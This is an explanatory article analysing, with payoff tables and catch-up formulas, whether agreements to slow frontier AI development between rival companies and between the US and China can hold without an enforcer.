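# Which agreements between competing AI developers can hold without an enforcer

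## Two questions about competing AI developers

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI. In the United States, these are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Several Chinese firms, including Alibaba, are trying to catch up. Each company wants to build a better model before its rivals do. Their governments compete too, above all the United States and China, which each fear that the other's industry will pull ahead.

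The competitors also share a danger. Many researchers worry that a sufficiently advanced system could escape human control, and such a disaster would also harm the firms and countries that had been more careful. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed "pacing the frontier", which means limiting how fast capabilities grow so that safety can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that the heads of several rival firms soon voiced support. The two economists also name an obstacle, which is that a firm may expect its competitors to carry on at full speed if it eases off.

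A promise between rivals is easier to rely on when somebody can make both of them keep it. No global authority can do this for states, a condition political scientists call anarchy. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites this as one reason a treaty limiting AI looks so hard to uphold.

Two companies in the same country are better placed, because their government could set a speed limit by law. But it may not do so. At the end of November 2026, Amodei was still asking for such a law, arguing that nothing else would ensure widespread compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Without one, the companies may not be free to bind each other by contract, because competitors who agree to slow down together risk looking like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to the Chinese edition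 of the UA.News article. The economist Li Gan points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that the industry's latest common pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, contains no penalties and no limit on speed.

An American law would not bind a Chinese laboratory either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows, because projects that nobody is pacing would otherwise overtake them.

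### Why both sides advance

How much the lack of an enforcer matters depends on what each side stands to gain and lose. A second paper by Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a simple numerical example. Two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or advance, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. In each cell below, the first number is what A gets and the second is what B gets.

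| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The four payoffs in the table are C = 2.5 for mutual restraint, T = 3.2 for advancing alone, R = 1.0 for a mutual race, and S = 0.6 for being the only one to hold back. Each figure combines the chance of avoiding a catastrophe with the value of controlling the technology and the cost of developing it. Gan chose the inputs for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so the payoffs are not empirical findings. The players in the example are two governments. Two companies face the same four outcomes, though their payoffs would surely differ.

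If B holds back, A gets 2.5 by holding back too and 3.2 by advancing, so advancing is better by 0.7. If B advances, A gets 0.6 by holding back and 1.0 by advancing, so advancing is better by 0.4. A therefore does better by advancing whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both advance and each gets 1.0, when each could have had 2.5 if both had held back.

A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by advancing, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Any payoffs in the same order (T above C, C above R, R above S) produce the same dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic test scenarios for AI safety, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. In one scenario, a defence minister is negotiating limits on autonomous strike drones with a rival state, and the minister's worst outcome is to accept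 the limits while the rival quietly accelerates.

That fear is only part of the problem. If A believes that B will hold back with probability *p*, A expects a payoff of 0.6 + 1.9*p* from holding back and 1.0 + 2.2*p* from advancing. Advancing is better by 0.4 + 0.3*p*, which is positive for every value of *p* and increases with *p*. With these payoffs, reassuring A about B's good intentions makes advancing slightly more attractive to A.

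### Promises that keep themselves

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, from which no party gains by departing alone. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) tests for this by asking whether any player would want to reconsider if all players announced their strategies at the same moment. Mutual restraint fails the test because either side would gain 0.7 by switching. The two cells in which only one side races also fail, because the side that holds back could get 1.0 instead of 0.6 by racing too. Only the mutual race passes, since a party that stopped alone would lose 0.4. Both parties therefore keep racing, although both dislike the outcome.

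A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps because it does better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it, given how the others would respond. Holt and Roth treat this as one way to interpret an equilibrium. Once the players have reached such an agreement, they keep it out of self-interest, without needing a court. A bare promise of mutual restraint is not self-enforcing if the parties choose only once and nobody can respond. But if a party can discover a breach and respond to it, breaking the promise may no longer benefit the one who breaks it (3.2).

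Suppose A tells B that it will hold back, but will start again if it finds B advancing. If A discovers a breach in time, both developers race, and B gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would have got by keeping its promise. B therefore holds back if it believes the threat and expects to be found out. If both developers make this threat, neither gains by breaking the agreement, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium.

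B should believe the threat only if it is credible, meaning that A would still want to carry it out when the time came. Here A would. Once B has broken the promise, A can wait and get 0.6 or restart and get 1.0. As Gan shows, the whole credibility of the response rests on R being larger than S. Had the race been so dangerous that it was worth only 0.5 to A, A would do better to sit still after a breach, and B could safely ignore the warning. (Rivals who meet again and again have further ways to answer each other.)

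Game theorists have two bodies of theory for agreements, with misleading names. Cooperative game theory studies the coalitions that agents form and what those coalitions do, assuming that some mechanism exists to enforce agreements. Noncooperative game theory assumes only that nobody outside the game will enforce a deal, so a deal must be an equilibrium to last. It does not assume that people are hostile. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) states the enforcement assumption, sets it aside, and uses noncooperative game theory to study how AI agents could come to cooperate.

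With Gan's payoffs, a court that reliably took more than 0.7 from anyone who advanced would make holding back the better choice whatever the other party did. The parties could then agree to mutual restraint and negotiate other matters, such as who pays for the inspectors. Holt and Roth note a trend in modern theory to model the court too, including its powers and fines, so that every agreement can be treated as noncooperative. States negotiating over AI have no such court, so whatever holds them to a deal has to come from the parties themselves.

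### When trust is the obstacle

Not everyone thinks that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Advancing alone may be worth much less than it seems, because a developer that wins by racing recklessly could lose control of what it has built. If the payoff for advancing alone falls below the payoff for mutual restraint, each side's best reply to restraint is restraint, while the best reply to advancing is still to advance. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, which is how *GT-HarmBench* classifies the adoption of safe practices.

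*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes both games in one model of two states racing toward superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all economically relevant work. The states race if they think the harm from losing control would be small relative to the benefit of winning. If they expect more harm, they can enter a region that the paper labels "Trust", in which both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race but each fears pausing while the other continues. If they expect enough harm, both pause. The boundaries between these outcomes also depend on how far ahead the leading state is, how much winning is worth, and how uncertain the technology is.

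In an assurance game, beliefs do matter. For example, with the 3.2 in the table lowered to 2.0 and the rest unchanged, A does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is above about 44 percent, and to advance if it thinks the chance is lower. Mutual restraint and the mutual race are both equilibria.

The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that a conversation would settle the matter, even though both sides prefer the same equilibrium. His argument appears in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*. In the altered table, A wants B to hold back even if A secretly plans to advance. If A holds back, it gets 2.5 when B also holds back and 0.6 when B advances. If A advances, it gets 2.0 when B holds back and 1.0 when B also advances. A therefore has reason to promise restraint in either case, so B learns nothing about A's plans from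 the promise. Each would keep the agreement if it expected the other to, but the agreement by itself gives neither a reason to expect that.

### What follows a pause, and what would hold

People who argue about slowing AI down often have different questions in mind. A forecast, or outcome prediction, describes what would happen if one particular actor took a given step, such as how B would respond if A paused and where A would end up. A stability claim is about everyone's choices at once, namely that if all hold back, none gains by leaving.

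ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* forecasts that the United States could slow down and keep more of its lead than many people expect. Fudenberg and Koh study stability, asking under what conditions profit-maximizing firms would slow down without a government making them. A reader could accept either answer without deciding on the other.

In the original table, both sides get 1.0 if they race. If A pauses alone, its payoff drops to 0.6, but if both pause, it rises to 2.5. So a pause would hurt A if B carried on and help A if B paused too. People arguing in public tend to slide from one claim to the other. After the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence, a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute replied that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Roussel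 and colleagues cite the reply as typical. It may be right about a moratorium that only America keeps, but it leaves open whether one that China also kept would be worth having, and whether it would last.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that, because mutual restraint can be stable, the other side will follow if one stops first. On Gan's payoffs, once A has stopped for good, B gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by holding back, so B advances. Mutual restraint was stable only because A stood ready to restart, and a party that pauses unconditionally gives that up. In Gan's model of three competing laboratories, when one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow part of the way, but the effect on risk is far smaller than that of a common rule.

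The two questions still depend on each other. Whether A gains by breaking an agreement depends on what B would do next, which has to be forecast. If the forecast assumes a response that never comes, the claim that the agreement is stable fails too. A forecast about a lone pause, in turn, depends on which game the parties are in. In an assurance game, B's best reply is to stop too if it can see that A has really stopped, so going first could work. In a prisoner's dilemma, B would do better to use A's pause to pull ahead.

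A proof that an outcome is stable does not show that it will happen, because other outcomes may be stable too. Roussel and colleagues note that their method identifies the stable outcomes, given what the players want, but does not predict which strategy the other player will choose. They give the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is stable, and the theory does not determine which one they will choose. The models of AI competition have the same limitation. Gan finds terms under which two countries would keep a pause, but states that mutual racing remains an equilibrium alongside it. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing can each sustain themselves.

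The theory can also predict too little cooperation, as it often does for people playing the prisoner's dilemma in laboratories. Holt and Roth think the concept of equilibrium is still useful in such cases, because cooperation that is not an equilibrium will be hard to maintain, and it helps to know that before relying on it. Their example is the hiring of law clerks in the American federal courts. Judges competed for the best students by hiring a little earlier than their colleagues, until they were making offers two years in advance on the basis of first-year grades. Almost everyone disliked the result. The latest attempt at reform when Holt and Roth wrote was a one-year moratorium that ended in September 2003. It was too early to know whether it had worked, but they predicted that more would have to change, because a judge who expected the others to wait would still have the same reason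 to hire early.

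## Predicting what follows when one developer slows down

A common objection to slowing down is that if one company stops, its competitors will build the same thing anyway, and if American companies stop, Chinese companies will. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that a moratorium on AI development would mean losing the competitive edge to China, according to Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), which cites Reuters.

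If one developer pauses, the others will probably carry on. It is less certain that they would soon get to where the first developer was going. If they did, the pause would only put a less careful developer in front. How soon they would get there depends on how far behind they are, how much of their progress comes from copying the developer that paused, whether they have the chips to continue alone, and whether they would change their own plans in response.

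### How long a halted leader stays ahead

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that people use the word "gap" for two quantities. The usual, backward-looking figure is how long ago the leader was at the laggard's present level. Estimating what the leader would lose by pausing requires the forward-looking figure, which is how long the laggard will take to reach the leader's present level.

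The two figures would be equal if the laggard kept up its current speed, but Gan explains why it might not. In his model, the laggard advances partly through its own research, at speed *a*, and partly through diffusion, meaning knowledge it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month, so with a gap of *G* the laggard moves at speed *a* + δ*G*. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks, so the laggard has less to copy each month and slows down. It covers the last stretch almost entirely through its own research.

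Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time in months, written T* (it has nothing to do with the payoff T):

T* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ, where *u* = δ*G*/*a*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, *G* is the gap at the moment of the halt, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at that moment.

Suppose a laggard is six months behind and has been keeping pace. If *u* is 3.92, about 80 percent of its progress comes from the leader. If δ is also 13.3 percent a month, the laggard draws level in ln(4.92)/0.133 = 12 months. At its original speed it would have taken six months, but by then it has closed only 69 percent of the gap. The other 31 percent takes another six months because the laggard keeps slowing, reaching a fifth of its original speed by the end.

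The 12 months are an assumption, though. Gan took the lead and the catch-up time from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published in August 2026. Gan then worked backward to the diffusion they imply, meaning the share of the laggard's progress that comes from the leader, and did not measure this share directly. If the catch-up time is 12 months, the share is 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead. If the share were only 50 percent, the same formula would predict that a six-month lead lasts 8.3 months. With no diffusion, the lead would last exactly six months.

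The replacement argument is strongest when the competitors are level. Then *G* and T* are both zero, and whoever stops falls behind at once. A company with a close rival therefore has much less room to pause alone than a country with a lead of several months.

### A leader that slows without stopping

A leader can also slow down without stopping. As long as it moves at least as fast as the laggard's own research, the laggard never overtakes it, because the laggard has less to copy as the gap closes. If the leader moves more slowly than that, the laggard eventually overtakes it unless the leader finishes first. In the example above, the laggard's own research runs at a fifth of the leader's original speed, so the leader could slow by nearly 80 percent and still stay ahead.

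The leader would have less time to react, however. If it slows to half speed, the gap shrinks toward 37 percent of its original size. If the leader then stopped completely, the laggard would catch up in less than seven months, rather than the 12 it would have needed before the slowdown. The leader could still look comfortably ahead, even though it could pause for much less time in an emergency before being caught.

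In Gan's fuller model, computing power grows and AI speeds up AI research. The leader stays ahead indefinitely if it uses about 0.86 percent of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. The figure is so low because Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace of research, and because the laggard's research runs at 13 percent of the pace a full-speed leader would have at the same capability and date. A leader that cut its share to 0.5 percent would fall behind after about 20 months.

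The timing of a slowdown matters too. The AI Futures Project suggests four rules that the US government could impose:

- a temporary halt to all work on frontier capabilities
- minimum shares of computing power for serving customers and for published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent
- a ban on using AI models less than about nine months old to do AI research
- a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe that each company may run, with outside assessors estimating the risk.

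The group prefers the risk ceiling because it would slow development late, when the systems are most dangerous and extra time is most useful. Gan tested similar rules with a foreign competitor that was behind and racing at full speed, and the ceiling did worst. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world. The middle column assumes that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, and the right-hand column assumes that both programs run to completion.

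| What the leader does | First to finish ends the danger | Both run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Limits research to 5% of computing power, with 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Keeps under a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

The ceiling cuts the risk from the leader's own program from 75 to 65 percent. But it slows the leader at high capability, which lets the laggard catch up when both systems are most dangerous. The limit on research spreads the delay over the whole period. The AI Futures Project partly concedes this point, noting that time spent at lower capability levels may be better if rivals can easily steal or copy a company's models.

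Like Gan's payoffs, these percentages are illustrative. The difference between the columns is a reason for caution, because a pause that looks excellent if the winner can make the loser's AI safe achieves little if the winner can't.

### What a US slowdown would do to Chinese AI

Gan's leader and laggard could be any two countries. For the United States and China, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that China was about six to seven months behind, close to the seven-month average that the research group Epoch AI found. The author suspects that the true lead is about two months longer, because Epoch dates models by their public release and American companies often keep their best ones in-house for months.

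ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without the benefit of following the leaders closely. It calls this benefit "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. One form is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Laggards also learn which techniques work, buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new, and sometimes steal secrets.

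The estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute calculated that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a 13-month lead, and that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories make up about half of that lead. ChinaTalk then considers two kinds of slowdown.

In one scenario, the US restricts inputs to AI development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects the US to lose a significant part of its lead as a result, but probably not all. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses proportionally less ground.

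In the other case, companies keep building but hold finished models back for longer to test them. If learning from American models saves Chinese companies about six months, and American companies wait an extra six months before each release, Chinese companies lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. The gap between American and Chinese companies might stay the same or even widen. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, since capabilities inside the American companies would keep growing at the same rate.

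ChinaTalk concludes that the US may not need an agreement with China in order to regulate. The mtslive post *America First* reaches a similar view. It finds the popular belief that Chinese companies advance mainly by copying American models hard to reconcile with the equally popular belief that they would race past if those models stopped improving. The author admits that this is speculation and wants someone to measure how much of each foreign model derives from American ones.

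The weakest part of the forecast is the estimate of how much distillation helps. ChinaTalk acknowledges that such estimates vary a good deal and that the evidence is scarce. The benefit may also be shrinking. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

If China can no longer copy, an American slowdown will no longer slow China down, but China will also lose one means of catching up. In Gan's model the second effect is larger, and halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. A laggard that copies little because it keeps pace through its own research overtakes a halted leader sooner, while one that depended on copying and has lost access takes longer.

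### Forecasts that China would pull ahead

Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead fits Gan's formula only if the laggard learns nothing from the leader. The more the laggard learns, the longer the leader can safely pause. But Amodei's rule is the prudent one for anyone who doubts the estimates of this learning, because it holds even if the laggard learns nothing.

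Qian finds that China's engineers, electricity, data and other advantages unrelated to copying are much weaker than they sound, though some people expect them to make China surge ahead. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but that cannot make up for the advanced chips it lacks. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

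Forecasts that China was about to catch up have failed before. In 2025, Heim wrote in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that "China will likely match U.S. AI model capabilities this year." In April 2026, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that the best Chinese models still lagged by several months or more. Heim thought total computing power mattered more than how the models compared, and a version of his article, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), puts the US share of the world's computing power at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent.

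Chips are also the fastest-changing part of the forecast. In November 2026 a US rule began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Such remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power, and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access, according to a Reuters source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

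This makes a short slowdown safer for the US than it looked a year ago, but it is weaker evidence about a long one. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Polyakova's *Who is winning the AI race* reports an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will meet half of China's demand for computing power by 2028. If that happens, more of China's progress will come from its own research, and that kind of progress does not slow as the gap closes.

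### The reaction of the rivals

In Gan's simulations the laggard races at full speed whatever the leader does, but a real government can choose whether to race. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American slowdown because it also wants AI to be safe, which would amount to an international regime without a treaty. Chinese commentators quoted by Sputnik see the same American debate as an attempt to contain China, but they were speaking to a Chinese state newspaper, and their comments are poor evidence of what Beijing would decide. Still, Amodei's proposal to slow down came with a call for tighter chip controls, and measures that widen the American lead could also make China less willing to follow.

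The AI Futures Project also wants American policy to depend on China's. The US would tighten its limits if China regulated in a similar way, loosen them if China accelerated, and speed up again if China were about to take the lead. Any forecast of the effect of an American slowdown would then have to say how long it would last, which depends on what China does.

An agreement would change the reaction these forecasts assume. The group estimates that the US can gain at most a year or so by slowing down alone if China doesn't follow, whereas an international agreement could provide years and potentially decades. Most people who discuss a complete pause want a mutual one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

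### Why a test of stability still needs a forecast

Suppose the US and China have both paused, and China secretly restarts. Until the US notices and restarts too, it is in the position of the halted leader, and T* is the time it has before China catches up. Gan uses the catch-up time this way when he asks whether an agreement could hold.

The dispute about how much China copies from the US therefore matters to the agreement too. Suppose the US needs ten months to discover a breach and restart. If 80 percent of China's progress before the pause had come from the US, China would need 12 months to overtake it, and the US would restart while still ahead. If the share had been 50 percent, China would need only 8.3 months and would already be ahead. Two negotiators could accept the same theory and inspection plan but, because they disagreed about this share, still disagree about whether the treaty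 was safe to sign.

They would also have to forecast how valuable catching up would be. Gan works through a case in which the laggard cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader waits until the end. The laggard overtakes the leader, but then it has nobody to copy, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. So cheating benefits the laggard only if it can do something valuable with a temporary lead, and the catch-up model cannot show whether it could.

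A forecast about a lone pause covers only one departure, but an agreement has to survive a departure by either side. The leader might also cheat, and Gan's equations for the laggard do not show how long the laggard would then have to respond. He assumes 12 months in his main example.

No one can check these forecasts by watching a working agreement either, because as long as both sides keep it, neither learns what would happen after a breach. A side that wrongly expects to get away with cheating may then break an agreement it would have been better off keeping.

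## What makes mutual restraint worth having

A developer that could break an agreement unnoticed may still prefer to keep it, depending on how much it values survival, money and control of the technology, and how dangerous it thinks each option is. Gan calculates the four payoffs from these factors, so his formulas can show which factors would make restraint the better choice.

### The parts of a payoff

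For two countries with equal stakes, Gan uses these inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Y | Value of surviving, apart from who controls the technology | 1 |
| Z | Value of controlling the technology outright | 4 |
| χ | A side's share of control if neither advances alone | 1/2 |
| p₀, p₁, p₂ | Chance of catastrophe if nobody, one side or both sides advance | 10%, 20%, 40% |
| c, d | Cost of developing, and cost of pausing | 0.8, 0.2 |

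A catastrophe destroys both Y and Z, but each side pays its costs regardless. Every payoff is therefore the value at stake, times the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, minus the cost:

- Mutual restraint: C = (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- Advancing alone: T = (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- Mutual race: R = (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- Holding back alone: S = (1 − p₁)Y − d = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

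Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a mutual race. Of this, 0.9 comes from lower risk and 0.6 from money saved. A side that breaks the agreement gains 1.6 in control but loses 0.3 through extra risk and 0.6 in costs, for a net gain of 0.7.

Making the pause safer would shrink this temptation but not remove it, because even a pause with no risk would be worth only 2.8, still less than 3.2.

The danger of advancing alone makes more difference. If a lone advance carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 20 percent, and Gan's other inputs stay the same, the payoff for advancing alone (T) falls to 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2. The payoff for holding back while the other side advances (S) also falls, to 0.4, because a catastrophe hits both sides. These figures come from applying Gan's formulas to a case he does not report.

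| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| **A advances** | 2.2, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game. The switch happens at a risk of 34 percent, where the payoff from defecting while the other party holds back (T) equals the payoff when both hold back (C). The parties still need a good deal of trust, because A does better to hold back only if it thinks B is more than 67 percent likely to do the same.

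Gan values control four times as much as survival, which not everyone would. With the lone-advance risk back at 20 percent, raising Y, the value of survival, from 1 to 5 gives C = 6.1, T = 6.4, R = 3.4 and S = 3.8. Each side would still like to advance alone (T > C). But if the other side is already advancing, it would rather lose the race than double the risk of catastrophe by joining in (S > R). Game theorists call this a game of chicken. Once Y exceeds 8, each side holds back whatever the other does.

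The two sides may also expect different shares of control. If the leader expects 60 percent and the laggard 40, mutual restraint is worth 2.86 to the leader but only 2.14 to the laggard. Even with a 40 percent risk, a lone advance is worth 2.2, so the laggard is still slightly tempted to cheat. The leader isn't, but it would race too because it knows the laggard is tempted.

### How the lead and the prize move the boundaries

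A lead has a similar effect in the two-state model by Roussel and colleagues. Four quantities determine whether each state races or pauses:

- the capability gap, which combines differences in computing power, research progress and wealth
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything
- the cost of losing control, measured against a value of 1 for winning safely
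- technological uncertainty, which gives the state that is behind a better chance of winning anyway.

In this model, a state that races has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses has none. Racing also gives a state a speed advantage worth 0.15 on the scale of the capability gap. One state still wins if both pause, so a mutual pause is more like a slow, careful race that the leader will probably win. This makes it more attractive to the leader than to the laggard.

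Roussel and colleagues chose the figure of 15 percent themselves rather than taking it from a survey. They first noted that median forecasts of human extinction are around 5 percent, that between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes that bad, and that the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome in an earlier survey was 31 percent.

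Suppose two states are level, the winner's advantage is 1, and the uncertainty is 0.1. If one races while the other pauses, the racing state's chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 percent. When the harm from losing control is 1, racing alone yields 0.57 and a mutual pause yields 0.50, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When the harm is 3, they are in an assurance game. Racing alone yields only 0.33, so each state would pause if it expected the other to pause. But a mutual race yields −0.03 and pausing alone yields −0.19, so each would still race if it expected the other to race.

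Roussel and colleagues plot the boundaries between four outcomes as curves. Their formulas give the following values for the cost of losing control, with the same winner's advantage and uncertainty as before:

| Leader's advantage | Both race | Trust needed | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
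| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

The states are in an assurance game wherever the table marks trust as needed. With a lead of 0.2, the leader is far enough ahead to pause even if its rival races. The laggard has little chance of winning a careful race, so it cuts corners unless it greatly fears a loss of control.

According to the paper, the incentive to race is strongest when the states are evenly matched, but its formulas put the peak at a small lead of about 0.13, close to what the laggard can gain by racing. At that lead, both states race unless the harm from losing control exceeds about 3.1.

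Restraint is easier when winning brings a smaller advantage. If that advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, two evenly matched states can sustain a pause once the harm from losing control exceeds 0.8, instead of 1.6. Once the harm exceeds 5.9, instead of 8.9, they pause without needing to trust each other. More uncertainty about the technology also makes restraint easier, because a state is less sure to win by cutting corners. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

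### Why the models disagree about the game

Most of this work starts from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which models teams deciding how much safety to give up for speed. Competition pushes them to give up more, which makes a disaster more likely. According to Roussel and colleagues, the harm from a catastrophe can't exceed the value of winning in this model. They remove that limit and replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing. Together, these changes produce two outcomes that the older model lacks, one where trust is needed and one where only the laggard races.

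Later models disagree about which game the parties are in, partly because they make different assumptions about how much risk a second racer adds. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), assumes that if either country accelerates, both bear the full harm of the added danger. Once one country has accelerated, the other adds no risk by doing the same, so its best reply is always to accelerate too. The game can therefore be Chicken only if the inputs are implausible.

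A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of being first. Its temptation to do so is that improvement multiplied by the difference in value between coming first and second. If accelerating raised the chance from 50 to 80 percent, the temptation would be 30 percent of that difference. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the temptation is greater than the shared harm, and an assurance game if it is smaller. Raising Gan's risk for a lone advance to 40 percent, the same as for a mutual race, amounts to making RAND's assumption.

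Despite its title, the RAND report doesn't claim that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma. It adds that restraint is easier to sustain if developers gain more from careful development than from accelerating alone before the decisive breakthrough, and if that breakthrough seems far off. The first condition probably fails for companies, because customers pay for the strongest model available now.

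A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a threshold for when a mutual pause is better than building alone. If winning has value W, doom has value −D and a mutual pause has value zero, pausing together is better once the chance of doom from building alone exceeds W/(W + D). The threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose to the other side, but this affects how much trust an agreement needs because a side that pauses alone risks losing.

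It is hard to argue that the nine-to-one ratio applies to every decision maker. One commenter notes that a leader who expects superintelligence to save them from dying of old age may value winning very highly. If a leader values winning as much as avoiding doom, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to avoid estimating these values by starting from what advocates of an American race already believe: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that states act rationally to survive. If so, China would have reason to sabotage or attack an American project before it was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal threat to its owner if it got out of control. Even if the owner kept control, whoever commanded the system would have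 enough power at home to end democracy. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who counts the military advantage only as a benefit. It shows that the danger grows with the advantage, but T falls below C only if the danger grows faster, which the argument doesn't show. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. If the advantage is decisive, it is also much worse to be the only side that held back, so an agreement requires more trust.

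Models that define the choices differently can reach other results. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would give the highest economic growth. If the parties are mainly tempted to sabotage each other, a promise to slow development would not remove that temptation.

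Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, also worries about attacks that happen before anyone has built the technology, but is more hopeful about cooperation. In his model, unlike the others, developers who share their knowledge all gain from the common pool, and gain more as others join. This raises C, and Young argues that cooperation can then be an equilibrium if inspections are affordable and punishments severe enough. However, he only sketches the proof, and the loss from being punished appears to have the wrong sign in it. The added benefit is worth taking seriously, but the theorem is weak support for it.

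Unlike states, companies can slow down by degrees, and there are more of them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative.

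Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win. Roussel's example shows the same pattern, with a payoff of −0.03 for a developer when both race and −0.19 when it pauses alone. A chief executive can therefore consistently warn about the technology and still build it.

The economists also find that if one firm credibly commits to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In a two-option prisoner's dilemma, the rivals would press ahead instead. This difference matters to any company thinking of going first, but its commitment isn't credible if it can quietly speed up again.

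### Perceived and actual risk

Developers act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. Gan describes his figures of 10, 20 and 40 percent as the stakes governments perceive. They are much lower than the 80 percent he found in simulations of a full-speed race.

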